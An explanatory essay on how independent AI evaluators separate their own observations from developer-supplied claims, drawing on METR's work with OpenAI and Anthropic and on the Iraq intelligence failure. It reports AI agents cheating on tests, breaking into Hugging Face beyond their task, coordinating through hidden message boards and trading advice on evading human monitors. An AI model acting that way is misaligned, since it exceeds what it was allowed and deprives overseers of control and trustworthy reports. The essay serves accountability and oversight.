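# How Third-Party Evaluators Scope Their Conclusions: Direct Observation and Inference from Developer-Supplied Documents

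## What an evaluator sees, what it is told and what it infers

Third-party evaluation is the testing and review of AI systems by people who did not build them. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Only a few organisations do it, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit; Apollo Research in London; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They test whether a model can break into a computer network or complete a long software project unaided, and they attack its safeguards. They also review the arguments of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic that a model is safe enough to release. They often publish their findings so that governments, customers and the public don't have to rely only on the developer's word.

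A third-party evaluator rarely works from its own evidence alone. The developer grants access to the model, writes the documents that describe its training, keeps the logs of its use inside the company and answers the evaluator's questions. The published conclusion therefore nearly always combines what the evaluator observed, what it was told and what it inferred from the two. Readers need to be able to tell these apart to judge how far to trust the conclusion.

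### Sorting a set of findings

A direct observation is something the evaluator saw, ran, counted or measured itself, under conditions it can describe. An attestation is a developer's statement that something is true, made so that the evaluator can rely on it. Developers also supply documents, data, logs and the results of their own tests. An inference is a conclusion that goes beyond anything observed or attested and rests on stated reasoning.

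Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on 50 hacking tasks and reports that the model solved 4 of them, that the developer did not train the model on these tasks, and that the model is safe to release. The report states all three claims as facts, but only the score is an observation. The evaluator ran the tasks and knows which version it tested, with what tools and how many attempts. The claim about training is an attestation, because the evaluator has never looked at the training data and is repeating what an employee of the developer told it. The claim about safety is an inference that depends on four assumptions: the 50 tasks resemble the hacking that does real harm, the evaluator got the model to perform as well as it can, customers will get the version that was tested, and someone has dealt with every danger other than hacking.

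If the attestation is false and the model was trained on the test tasks (evaluators call this contamination), the score would normally be too high, and the model's real ability would be lower than 4 in 50 suggests. That error is on the safe side for a reader worried about hacking, but it would undermine a claim that the model is *good* at hacking, say as a tool for defending networks. How much an attestation matters therefore depends on the conclusion it supports. The safety conclusion depends most on the attestation that the developer will release the same model the evaluator tested, which the summary does not include.

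In practice, even an evaluator's direct observations can depend on a judgment. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that set out to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose beyond 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, which is too wide to be useful. METR did not treat any of these estimates as robust.

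METR still inferred that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared. It therefore did not believe that the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. This conclusion depended in good part on OpenAI's numbers, though anyone who saw only the verdict and the words "independent external evaluation" would assume it rested on METR's tests. METR's readers can know this because METR named OpenAI as the source of the scores in the same sentence that draws the conclusion.

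The case also shows why it helps to distinguish an evaluation from an assessment. The glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a particular test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim, which may also draw on documents, interviews and a review of processes. In this sense, METR's time-horizon run was an evaluation that informed its assessment of the threshold. The field has not settled on these meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that operate them, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "assessment" for either or both. The narrower meaning of "evaluation" helps anyone tracing evidence, because an evaluation then yields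 observations for whoever ran it, and the reader can check who that was. If the developer ran and reported the test, the result is developer-supplied material, however good the test.

### Why the source of a finding matters

Companies know much more about their own models than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in what people believe about them, which outsiders often don't. Brundage and colleagues note that company statements benefit from inside access but lack the credibility of a third party's, while third parties often lack the access they would need to judge the risk. Readers give an outside report extra weight because its writers are independent, but only what those writers examined deserves that weight. When an evaluator repeats a developer's claim without attribution, the claim looks like an independent finding although nobody independent has looked into it. This can happen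 without anyone lying, for example when an editor cuts "according to the developer" from a summary to save a line.

A developer can also gain credibility by citing an outside evaluator. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, which OpenAI was running in a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company engaged external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The next sentence adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked with the company on a third-party assessment that informed OpenAI's own analysis. Both sentences may well be accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that METR had vouched for OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains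 that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their scope.

An evaluator can sometimes learn more from a developer's records than from its own tests. If a model does nothing dangerous in 50 test runs, its true rate of dangerous acts could still be about 6%, because at that rate about 1 in 20 such series would contain no dangerous acts by chance. If a developer's log of 100,000 working sessions contains 20 dangerous acts, the rate is near 1 in 5,000, provided that the log is complete and the developer's monitoring recognised the acts when they occurred. These are large assumptions, but an evaluator that can check them even partly may learn more from the log than from its own small test.

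In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. A test would probably not have shown as much about how roughly 1,200 agents behaved together over several days. But the investigators had not collected these records themselves, and they could not establish from the contents alone that the set was complete. After METR noted gaps in an earlier draft of its findings, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set, which still missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

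A developer's attestation can strengthen an evaluator's observations. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers raised its confidence that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. OpenAI's employees knew things about the model's training that METR could not discover by running tasks. The value of their answers depended on their knowledge and candour, and METR told its readers that it had relied on them.

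It is therefore more useful to ask what each piece of evidence can support than to make a fixed ranking of the kinds of evidence. A successful test run is excellent evidence that a model can do something, but a failed run is poor evidence that it cannot, because a better setup might have succeeded. A log of real use is good evidence of how often something has happened in that use, but weak evidence about uses that nobody has tried yet.

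Other professions also have to reach conclusions largely from what interested parties choose to tell them, for readers who cannot check for themselves. Intelligence analysts rely on informants whose motives they can only guess at, financial auditors give an opinion on accounts prepared by the company's own managers, and nuclear inspectors start from a state's declaration of the material it holds. AI evaluators are in a weaker position than auditors and inspectors, who can generally point to a law or a treaty when they ask for records. AI evaluators mostly work by invitation, under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work.

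### Kinds of engagement

How much an evaluator observes directly depends heavily on its task. In independent testing, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, it runs the model and produces its own results. In an incident investigation, it reconstructs a past event, mostly from the developer's records.

An evaluator may also review the developer's own case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument, along with other materials. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's case that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. In such work,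 the reviewer mainly observes a text. It can see for itself when a step in the argument does not follow, but it relies on the developer for the facts the argument starts from, unless it finds a way to check them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms are themselves developers of frontier models, divides third-party work by the function it serves for the developer:

- *Confirmation* examines how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. The outsider may run the developer's tests again, review their design, or go through the whole chain of reasoning from results to decision.
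- *Robustness* work puts the developer's safety claims to the test by other methods, which the outsider chooses. It includes adversarial testing, in which specialists try to defeat the safeguards as a criminal might.
- *Supplementation* lends the developer skills or labour that it lacks, for instance a biologist who designs a test for the company's internal use.

These functions can involve direct observation or reliance on what the developer reports. In confirmation, for example, a third party may repeat a developer's test and observe the results directly, or it may read the developer's safety argument and perhaps never observe the model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents show the design the developer intended, which may differ from what is actually in operation, and that a review of test designs cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests. Readers therefore learn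 very little from a statement that a third party "confirmed" a result unless they know whether it ran tests or read documents.

In supplementation, the biologist's expertise may make a test much better, but judging the developer's claims was never the biologist's job. A developer that mentions such help in a release document deserves credit for competence, but the help is not an independent check.

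Incident investigation has no obvious place in the scheme. The Forum based its division on the two questions that developers' safety frameworks address, how capable a model is and whether its protections are sufficient, whereas an investigation starts from an event. The Hugging Face work resembles robustness in that the investigators did their own analysis, but nearly all the data came from the company whose agents had caused the incident.

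### The GPT-4 tests of 2023

An early and much-discussed evaluation shows how easily an observation of one thing can be mistaken for a finding about another. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously by acquiring money and computing power and setting up copies of itself without human help. Based on preliminary experiments, the team found the model ineffective at this.

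The observation was sound for the models the team tested, but those were early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and had no access to the version that went on sale. That version could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI added that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

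Later the same year, the team was able to compare a pre-release version of GPT-4 with the released version. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built simple agents by connecting language models to software that let them run commands and browse the web. They gave the agents 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a volunteer. One agent used the pre-release model and another used the released model, with nearly the same software. The agent with the released model completed more tasks, three more by the count in ARC Evals' own summary. Kinniment and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a possible cause, since OpenAI had trained the released model further for helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, because the pre-release model could also process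 much less text at a time.

The agents they tested were all still far from replicating on their own, so the early verdict happened to hold for the released model too. But the spring tests had not established this. Applying their finding to the released model meant inferring that it did not differ from the earlier version in any way that mattered, and OpenAI's own account gave reason to doubt that from the start.

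After some people came to think of METR as GPT-4's auditor, METR publicly clarified that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, on which it had done similar work. It described both projects as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect the decision to release, and the team had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. These limits came from what the two sides had agreed before testing began, so more hours of testing would not have removed them.

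## Agreeing the question, the access and the right to publish

An evaluator can rarely improve terms like those of the GPT-4 tests once the work has begun, because it has already given the developer much of what the developer wanted. Before the first test, the two sides therefore need to agree on the claim to examine, the model version, the dates, the topics to leave out, the access, and who decides what is published.

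### Settling the terms

The evaluator and developer first agree on the claim to be tested, because it determines what access the evaluator needs. The claim has to be narrower than whether a model is safe in general, which nobody can test. For example, an evaluator can test whether the version that customers will receive on 1 October can break into a simulated company network without human help. For this, the evaluator needs that version of the model and a network to attack. To find out whether the developer notices when its own agents misbehave, the evaluator would need logs and interviews with staff, and might never run the model.

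A developer may keep changing a model while outsiders test it, as happened with GPT-4. The agreement should state whether the evaluator will then retest the model or limit its conclusion to the version it tested. Dates also matter in an investigation or a review of records, because they determine which events count.

An exclusion is a topic that the two sides agreed not to evaluate. Exclusions should be listed in both the agreement and the published report. If a report on hacking doesn't mention biological weapons, some readers will take the omission as good news. A scope limitation is something the evaluator needed to examine to support its conclusion but could not, so it weakens that conclusion.

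Access is often the hardest term to agree on, because each side has secrets to protect. *Position* (2025), a position paper on external evaluation, describes a "privacy problem" when one party needs information that the other wants to keep private, and a "mutual privacy problem" when this is true in both directions. For example, the evaluator wants to hide its test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them, while the developer wants to hide the training data, which the evaluator would like to search for those questions. One solution is for the developer to run the search and attest to the result. The access agreement therefore determines how much of the final report will rely on what the developer says rather than on what the evaluator can check.

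The agreement on publication should state who may delete text and on what grounds, whether the developer must approve the whole report, and what the evaluator may disclose if the developer withdraws. Suppose ten developers each commission a review on terms that let them stop publication, and the three that receive unfavourable reviews do so. The public then sees only the seven favourable reports. Each may be accurate, but a reader who infers that developers generally pass such reviews will be wrong.

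### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The public knows more than usual about the terms on which METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general outline, and METR did so at length.

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract with METR. They reached the agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and started that evening. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August. METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

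The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What prompts and instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate instances of the models work together to a significant degree, and how?
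7. Did the nature of ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark on which OpenAI was testing the agents, contribute to the behaviour?

The first six closely resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations shortly before. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the software store through which the agents later communicated, on that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but the start date rests on OpenAI's statement because whether an agent had gained such access earlier was out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. In the version of the report on Redwood's website, METR and Redwood helpfully put the dates in scope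 directly below the publication date.

The investigators did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's inquiry, OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

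These terms can be compared with METR's earlier proposal for such work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but also saw value in narrower first inquiries that would establish basic facts quickly.

| What METR's proposal called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
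| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No use of the main model; use of GPT-5.6 Sol, largely to analyse the records |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
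| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

The missing model was a research system that METR calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of it. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This limited the scope of the investigation, though it may have been a sensible precaution. The seventh question is about a cause, and the natural way to answer it would be to give the same model tasks it could solve honestly and see whether it still looked for ways to cheat. Without the model, the investigators had to infer the answer from what the agents had written and done.

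Working on the premises also meant that the investigators could not return to the data while they were writing elsewhere. One agent had agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances but benefit the others, and METR could not confirm afterwards that the agent had carried it out. The investigators had also seen many similar examples of another kind of reasoning, but had failed to collect them before they left. An agreement can reduce this problem by letting the evaluator send queries to the developer until publication, although the answers would then be developer-supplied.

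### What the boundaries kept out of view

Events soon showed how much excluding the question of a wider pattern can matter. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported on 7 September that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents traded advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

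The August report contained a hint of this in a footnote, where METR mentions that several OpenAI researchers had told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators did not pursue this because the wider pattern was out of scope. Nothing in their findings was wrong, and they had listed the exclusion openly. But their account of those few days, however complete, gave readers no grounds to conclude that the Hugging Face attack was an isolated event.

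The choice of questions can also mislead readers even when every statement in a report is accurate. In answer to the seventh question, METR reports that an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks look for ways to cheat the scoring, and in doing so they find Artifactory and, through it, the message board. This finding is plausible and useful, but because the questions covered the benchmark and not training, readers learn how the test contributed to the attack and nothing about how OpenAI's training did. They could easily conclude that a faulty test was the main cause, which METR never claims.

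### Who may delete what

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report beyond the general description of scope and terms. It commented on drafts on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. METR states that, besides removing information, it made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR and OpenAI published their separate reports at the same time on 26 August.

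Where OpenAI had removed something, the investigators tried to agree with the company on wording to mark the gap. They also put a "redaction summary statement" on the first page, stating that, apart from deletions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had deleted something important and refused to let them describe the gap, they would have had to disclose in that statement that there was one.

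The statement is valuable because people who had read the full text made it, but its limits are easy to miss. It covers only information important to those readers' own conclusions on seven questions, and a security specialist with a different question might badly need the deleted details. It also doesn't cover changes of tone and emphasis, which are not redactions. Such a statement protects readers only if the developer has no control over its wording, and the two sides should put that condition in the agreement.

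When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it judged the redactions by their scope, justification, balance and materiality. The same four criteria are useful for the Hugging Face report, where METR was itself subject to redactions.

*Scope* concerns how much is missing and from which parts. The private version of the Hugging Face report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others in curly brackets so that readers could tell its words from the agents'. This makes the agents' motives harder to judge, because a paraphrase already contains an interpretation. METR admits it was unsure what part of the original meant in some of the passages it paraphrased.

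*Justification* concerns the reason for a deletion and whether it fits the passage. OpenAI usually said it was protecting intellectual property. That reason is easy to accept for details of how it had trained HPIM, which competitors would like to know. But outsiders can't check whether a particular passage would have revealed anything sensitive, so someone who has read it needs to tell them whether the reason applies.

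A company could have a good reason for every deletion and still mislead readers through a lack of *balance*, by keeping equally sensitive passages that made it look good. METR reduced this problem by selecting the 30 passages itself, as the most important ones to include, so OpenAI controlled the number of quotations but did not choose the most flattering.

A deletion is *material* if the missing text would change a reader's conclusion. Some of the agents' software environments crashed and reset during the attack, which erased part of the record. METR first calculated that 7.5% of the agents' running time on the message board was lost this way, then lowered the estimate to 3 to 4%. OpenAI deleted the reasons for the correction, so readers have to take it on trust, though a second method METR used gave a consistent result. Even a 7.5% loss would hardly weaken the evidence that hundreds of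 agents joined the attack, so the deletion is immaterial to that finding. It could matter a good deal to the question of whether a single agent did something during the lost time.

The same test can give a less reassuring result when the redacted text is part of an attestation. In an online comment, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. They covered details and exact language of the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. According to Sato, none of them affected METR's conclusions. Yet the checklist was one of METR's reasons for trusting its own measurements, and the value of an answer depends on the exact wording of the question. For instance, if an evaluator asks whether the developer "deliberately" trained a model to hide its reasoning, a truthful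 "no" doesn't rule out that it did so by accident. Readers of the GPT-5 report know that METR found the answers reassuring, but they can't judge whether they would have agreed.

### The dispute over independence

Critics attacked the terms of the Hugging Face investigation as soon as METR published them. Fortune (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days on site, why OpenAI had confined them to the attack on Hugging Face, and why they had no access to the model mainly responsible. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". Nolan reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Wildeford compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have a few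 days to read thousands of pages of logs.

The comparison is fair about the time but fits the evidence less well, because the investigators received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. "Wreckage" suits HPIM better, since nobody could run it any longer. OpenAI fixed the dates and held the right to redact, but it did not dictate all the terms, since six of the seven questions followed the pattern of METR's own earlier proposal.

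David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access, and have to weigh how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion," he said. More days on site would not have answered this objection. Krueger wanted dozens of investigators from organisations that aren't cultivating a relationship with the company, with as much time and access as they need.

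In a footnote, the investigators concede that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected judgment calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also argue that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing additional data while its own inquiry was still under way.

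The complaint about scope concerns questions the report leaves unanswered, and gives no reason to doubt the answers it does give. Krueger's complaint concerns dependence on the company, which could distort those answers. The report includes findings the company would not welcome, such as that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that agents often recognised it was out of scope. This is some evidence against gross distortion. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, because the investigators say their relationship with the company affected how they handled the text. Readers can therefore rely more on the report's counts and quoted reasoning than on its evaluative language. For example, METR writes that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", but it also hopes the company will cooperate with it again.

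It would also help to know who at OpenAI decided what to redact from the report, since a communications department and a board committee would have different reasons for deleting a sentence. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked what role OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with "independent auditors". If that phrase refers to METR and Redwood, it overstates what they had agreed to do, since the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own inquiry was outside their scope. An agreement could easily name the person or body that decides on redactions, and the report could include that name.

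### Two other sets of terms

The investigation followed two METR projects from the same year whose terms differed from its own. In May, METR published a cross-industry assessment of the risk that companies' internal AI agents might act against them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and The Decoder reports that they contributed their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks the four companies for a process that offered more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier external evaluations.

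No company had to approve the public text of that report, so no participant could insist that METR soften an unwelcome finding before it appeared. METR concluded that internal agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. The four AI companies probably would not have chosen to publish that about themselves. METR did not think that the agents could make these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

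But the terms also let a company withdraw if it disliked what METR was finding, without readers learning that it had ever taken part. The company with the most worrying agents would have the strongest reason to do this. Readers can't tell whether any company withdrew, so they can't conclude from the four names that METR examined only these companies, or that the findings would have been as mild if every company that started had stayed. METR could have fixed this by getting participants to agree that it would publish the number of companies that withdrew, without naming them.

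METR's June report covered GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model whose frequent cheating spoiled the measurement of its time horizon. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. The published text contains unflattering material, so the review plainly did not prevent criticism. But the agreement covers what METR learned in confidence, including things it might have wanted to add. If the report omits some aspect of the model's training, readers can't infer that METR found nothing of interest there.

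The two projects show why a phrase such as "editorially independent" gives readers too little information. A company may be able to keep itself out of a report even if it can't change the wording, and it may be unable to hide that the evaluation took place even if it reviews the full text. Readers need to know which of these powers the developer had. An evaluator should therefore insist on the right to publish the terms of the agreement, as METR did for the Hugging Face investigation, even if it has to give way on other points.

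### Access by agreement and access by law

In all these cases, the evaluators had access because the developer agreed to it. A developer that grants access by agreement can also refuse it, narrow it or decline to renew it, and the evaluator's main remedy is to withdraw, and to say so publicly if the contract allows. When the law requires access, an authority sets the question, and a company that refuses faces a penalty.

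The German wiki case shows the difference. After the Hugging Face attack, the Democratic congressmen Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Yet the European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki. As Nolan explains, no American law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, whereas Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious ones to the EU's AI Office. Providers have 15 days to report an incident, or two days for the most severe.

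A duty to report incidents is still much weaker than a right to inspect the model. The Commission receives the developer's account of the incident, which is an attestation, and need not share it with anyone. In this case it would not disclose even when the report had arrived. Other provisions of the AI Act go further. They empower the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, to request access to the model, including its source code, and to fine a provider that withholds access. An expert appointed by the Commission would not depend on the developer's goodwill for the next assignment, which would answer the core of Krueger's objection.

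Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Otherwise a signatory has to bring in an evaluator, but the two sides still negotiate much of how the evaluation proceeds. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that the California legislature has passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations. How much such an organisation could establish for itself would depend on whether it could demand records or only request them.

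Evaluators can also try to improve the contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. A common minimum makes it easier for one evaluator to refuse bad terms, provided the developer can't hire another who accepts them.

Investigators with legal powers would still need a developer's cooperation. During the Hugging Face investigation, nine OpenAI researchers explained to the investigators how the company had assembled its datasets. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, which they could write only because they had by then learned what kinds of records existed and where the gaps might be. An official who could demand any file would still have to know which one to ask for, and employees who fear a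 fine may volunteer less than those researchers did.

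## Recording how each finding is known

An evaluator working on a developer's premises collects claims faster than it can check them. An engineer explains how the company chose a dataset, a search returns a number, and a colleague remembers a transcript that seemed to show the same thing. A few weeks later, all three can appear in a draft as plain statements, with nobody sure where each came from. Even careful evaluators lose track of such details. METR's list of the searches it ran on its first visit to OpenAI includes "some other sweeps we no longer recall".

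The remedy is an evidence record, a working document that the evaluator keeps from the first day. Every finding gets an entry that gives its source, how the source knew, what the evaluator checked, what it assumed, and which conclusions depend on it. For example, METR states in its summary that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, the program that would grade their hacking tasks, rather than to steal the answers. Details further on in the report are enough to fill in an entry for this finding:

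- *Source:* AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to read the transcripts.
- *How the source knew:* They read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. They classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts.
- *Checks:* METR had no time to inspect the classifications in detail.
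- *Assumptions:* The agents' written reasoning shows why they acted, the agents that joined in that hour resemble the others, and an AI reader can tell the two motives apart. METR believes the motives were often ambiguous.
- *Dependent conclusions:* METR's answer to the question of how the agents reasoned, and any advice to developers that takes this motive for granted.

The entry shows why METR wrote "seemed" and why an editor should not delete the word. It doesn't refute the finding, which METR also supports with quotations from individual agents.

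People are most likely to skip the list of dependent conclusions, because it is useful only when something changes. During their first two visits, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a joint project. On the third, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. An evaluator that has listed what depends on such a reading can correct it in an hour, without rereading the whole draft and possibly missing sentences it affects.

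### How the warnings dropped out of the Iraq estimate

Intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem for much longer, and one serious failure shaped their present rules. In October 2002, the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and mobile plants for making biological agents. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found neither the stockpiles nor the plants. Two official reports traced what had gone wrong: the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the presidential WMD Commission's *Report to the President* (2005).

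Nearly all the evidence for the mobile plants came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named "Curveball", who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let American analysts question him directly. The WMD Commission concluded that he had made the story up.

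The "checks" entry in an evidence record would have been nearly empty. The DIA saw its role as passing on the German reports and did not try to establish whether Curveball was truthful, while analysts assumed that somebody had. The estimate also relied on other human sources for its claims about the mobile plants. The DIA had identified one of them as a fabricator in May 2002 but had failed to withdraw his report, so the report still appeared to corroborate Curveball.

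The warnings also faded as the claim passed from one document to the next. In December 2000, an American intelligence report still said that a single source had claimed Iraq had produced biological agents, and that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2002, the estimate presented the mobile plants as fact, although Curveball was still the main source.

The Senate committee used the term "layering" for a related fault, in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, satellite images showed tanker trucks of a type that analysts associated with chemical weapons. The analysts inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and from the movements that it was making them again. The estimate then put the stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year. If each of these three inferences has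 a 70% chance of being right when the one before it is right, the chance that all three are right is only about 34%. A writer who treats each step as settled before taking the next will miss this. The initial evidence was also weak, since the WMD Commission found that the apparent increase in activity at the sites may have come from satellites photographing them more often.

Further warnings disappeared when governments wrote for the public. In March 2002, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". In September the government published a dossier based on the committee's work, and Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found that the dossier's judgments went to the outer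 limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them. It also found that the dossier had not made the committee's warnings about that intelligence clear enough, and called this a serious weakness. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes of an order, without explaining that the claim was thought to refer to battlefield munitions.

The public version of the October estimate left out phrases such as "we judge" and the admission that analysts had little specific information about the chemical stockpile. The Senate committee concluded that this misrepresented the agencies' judgments to a public that could not read the classified text. An evaluator can guard against this by checking each sentence of its public summary against the entry that supports it, preferably after the final edits.

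### What the intelligence directives require

In 2004 Congress ordered regular reviews of whether US intelligence agencies' analysis properly expressed its uncertainties. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued directives on analysis and on sourcing. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the later version of the directive on analysis (Directive 203), sets a scale of probability words and requires analysts to separate the information they received from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions.

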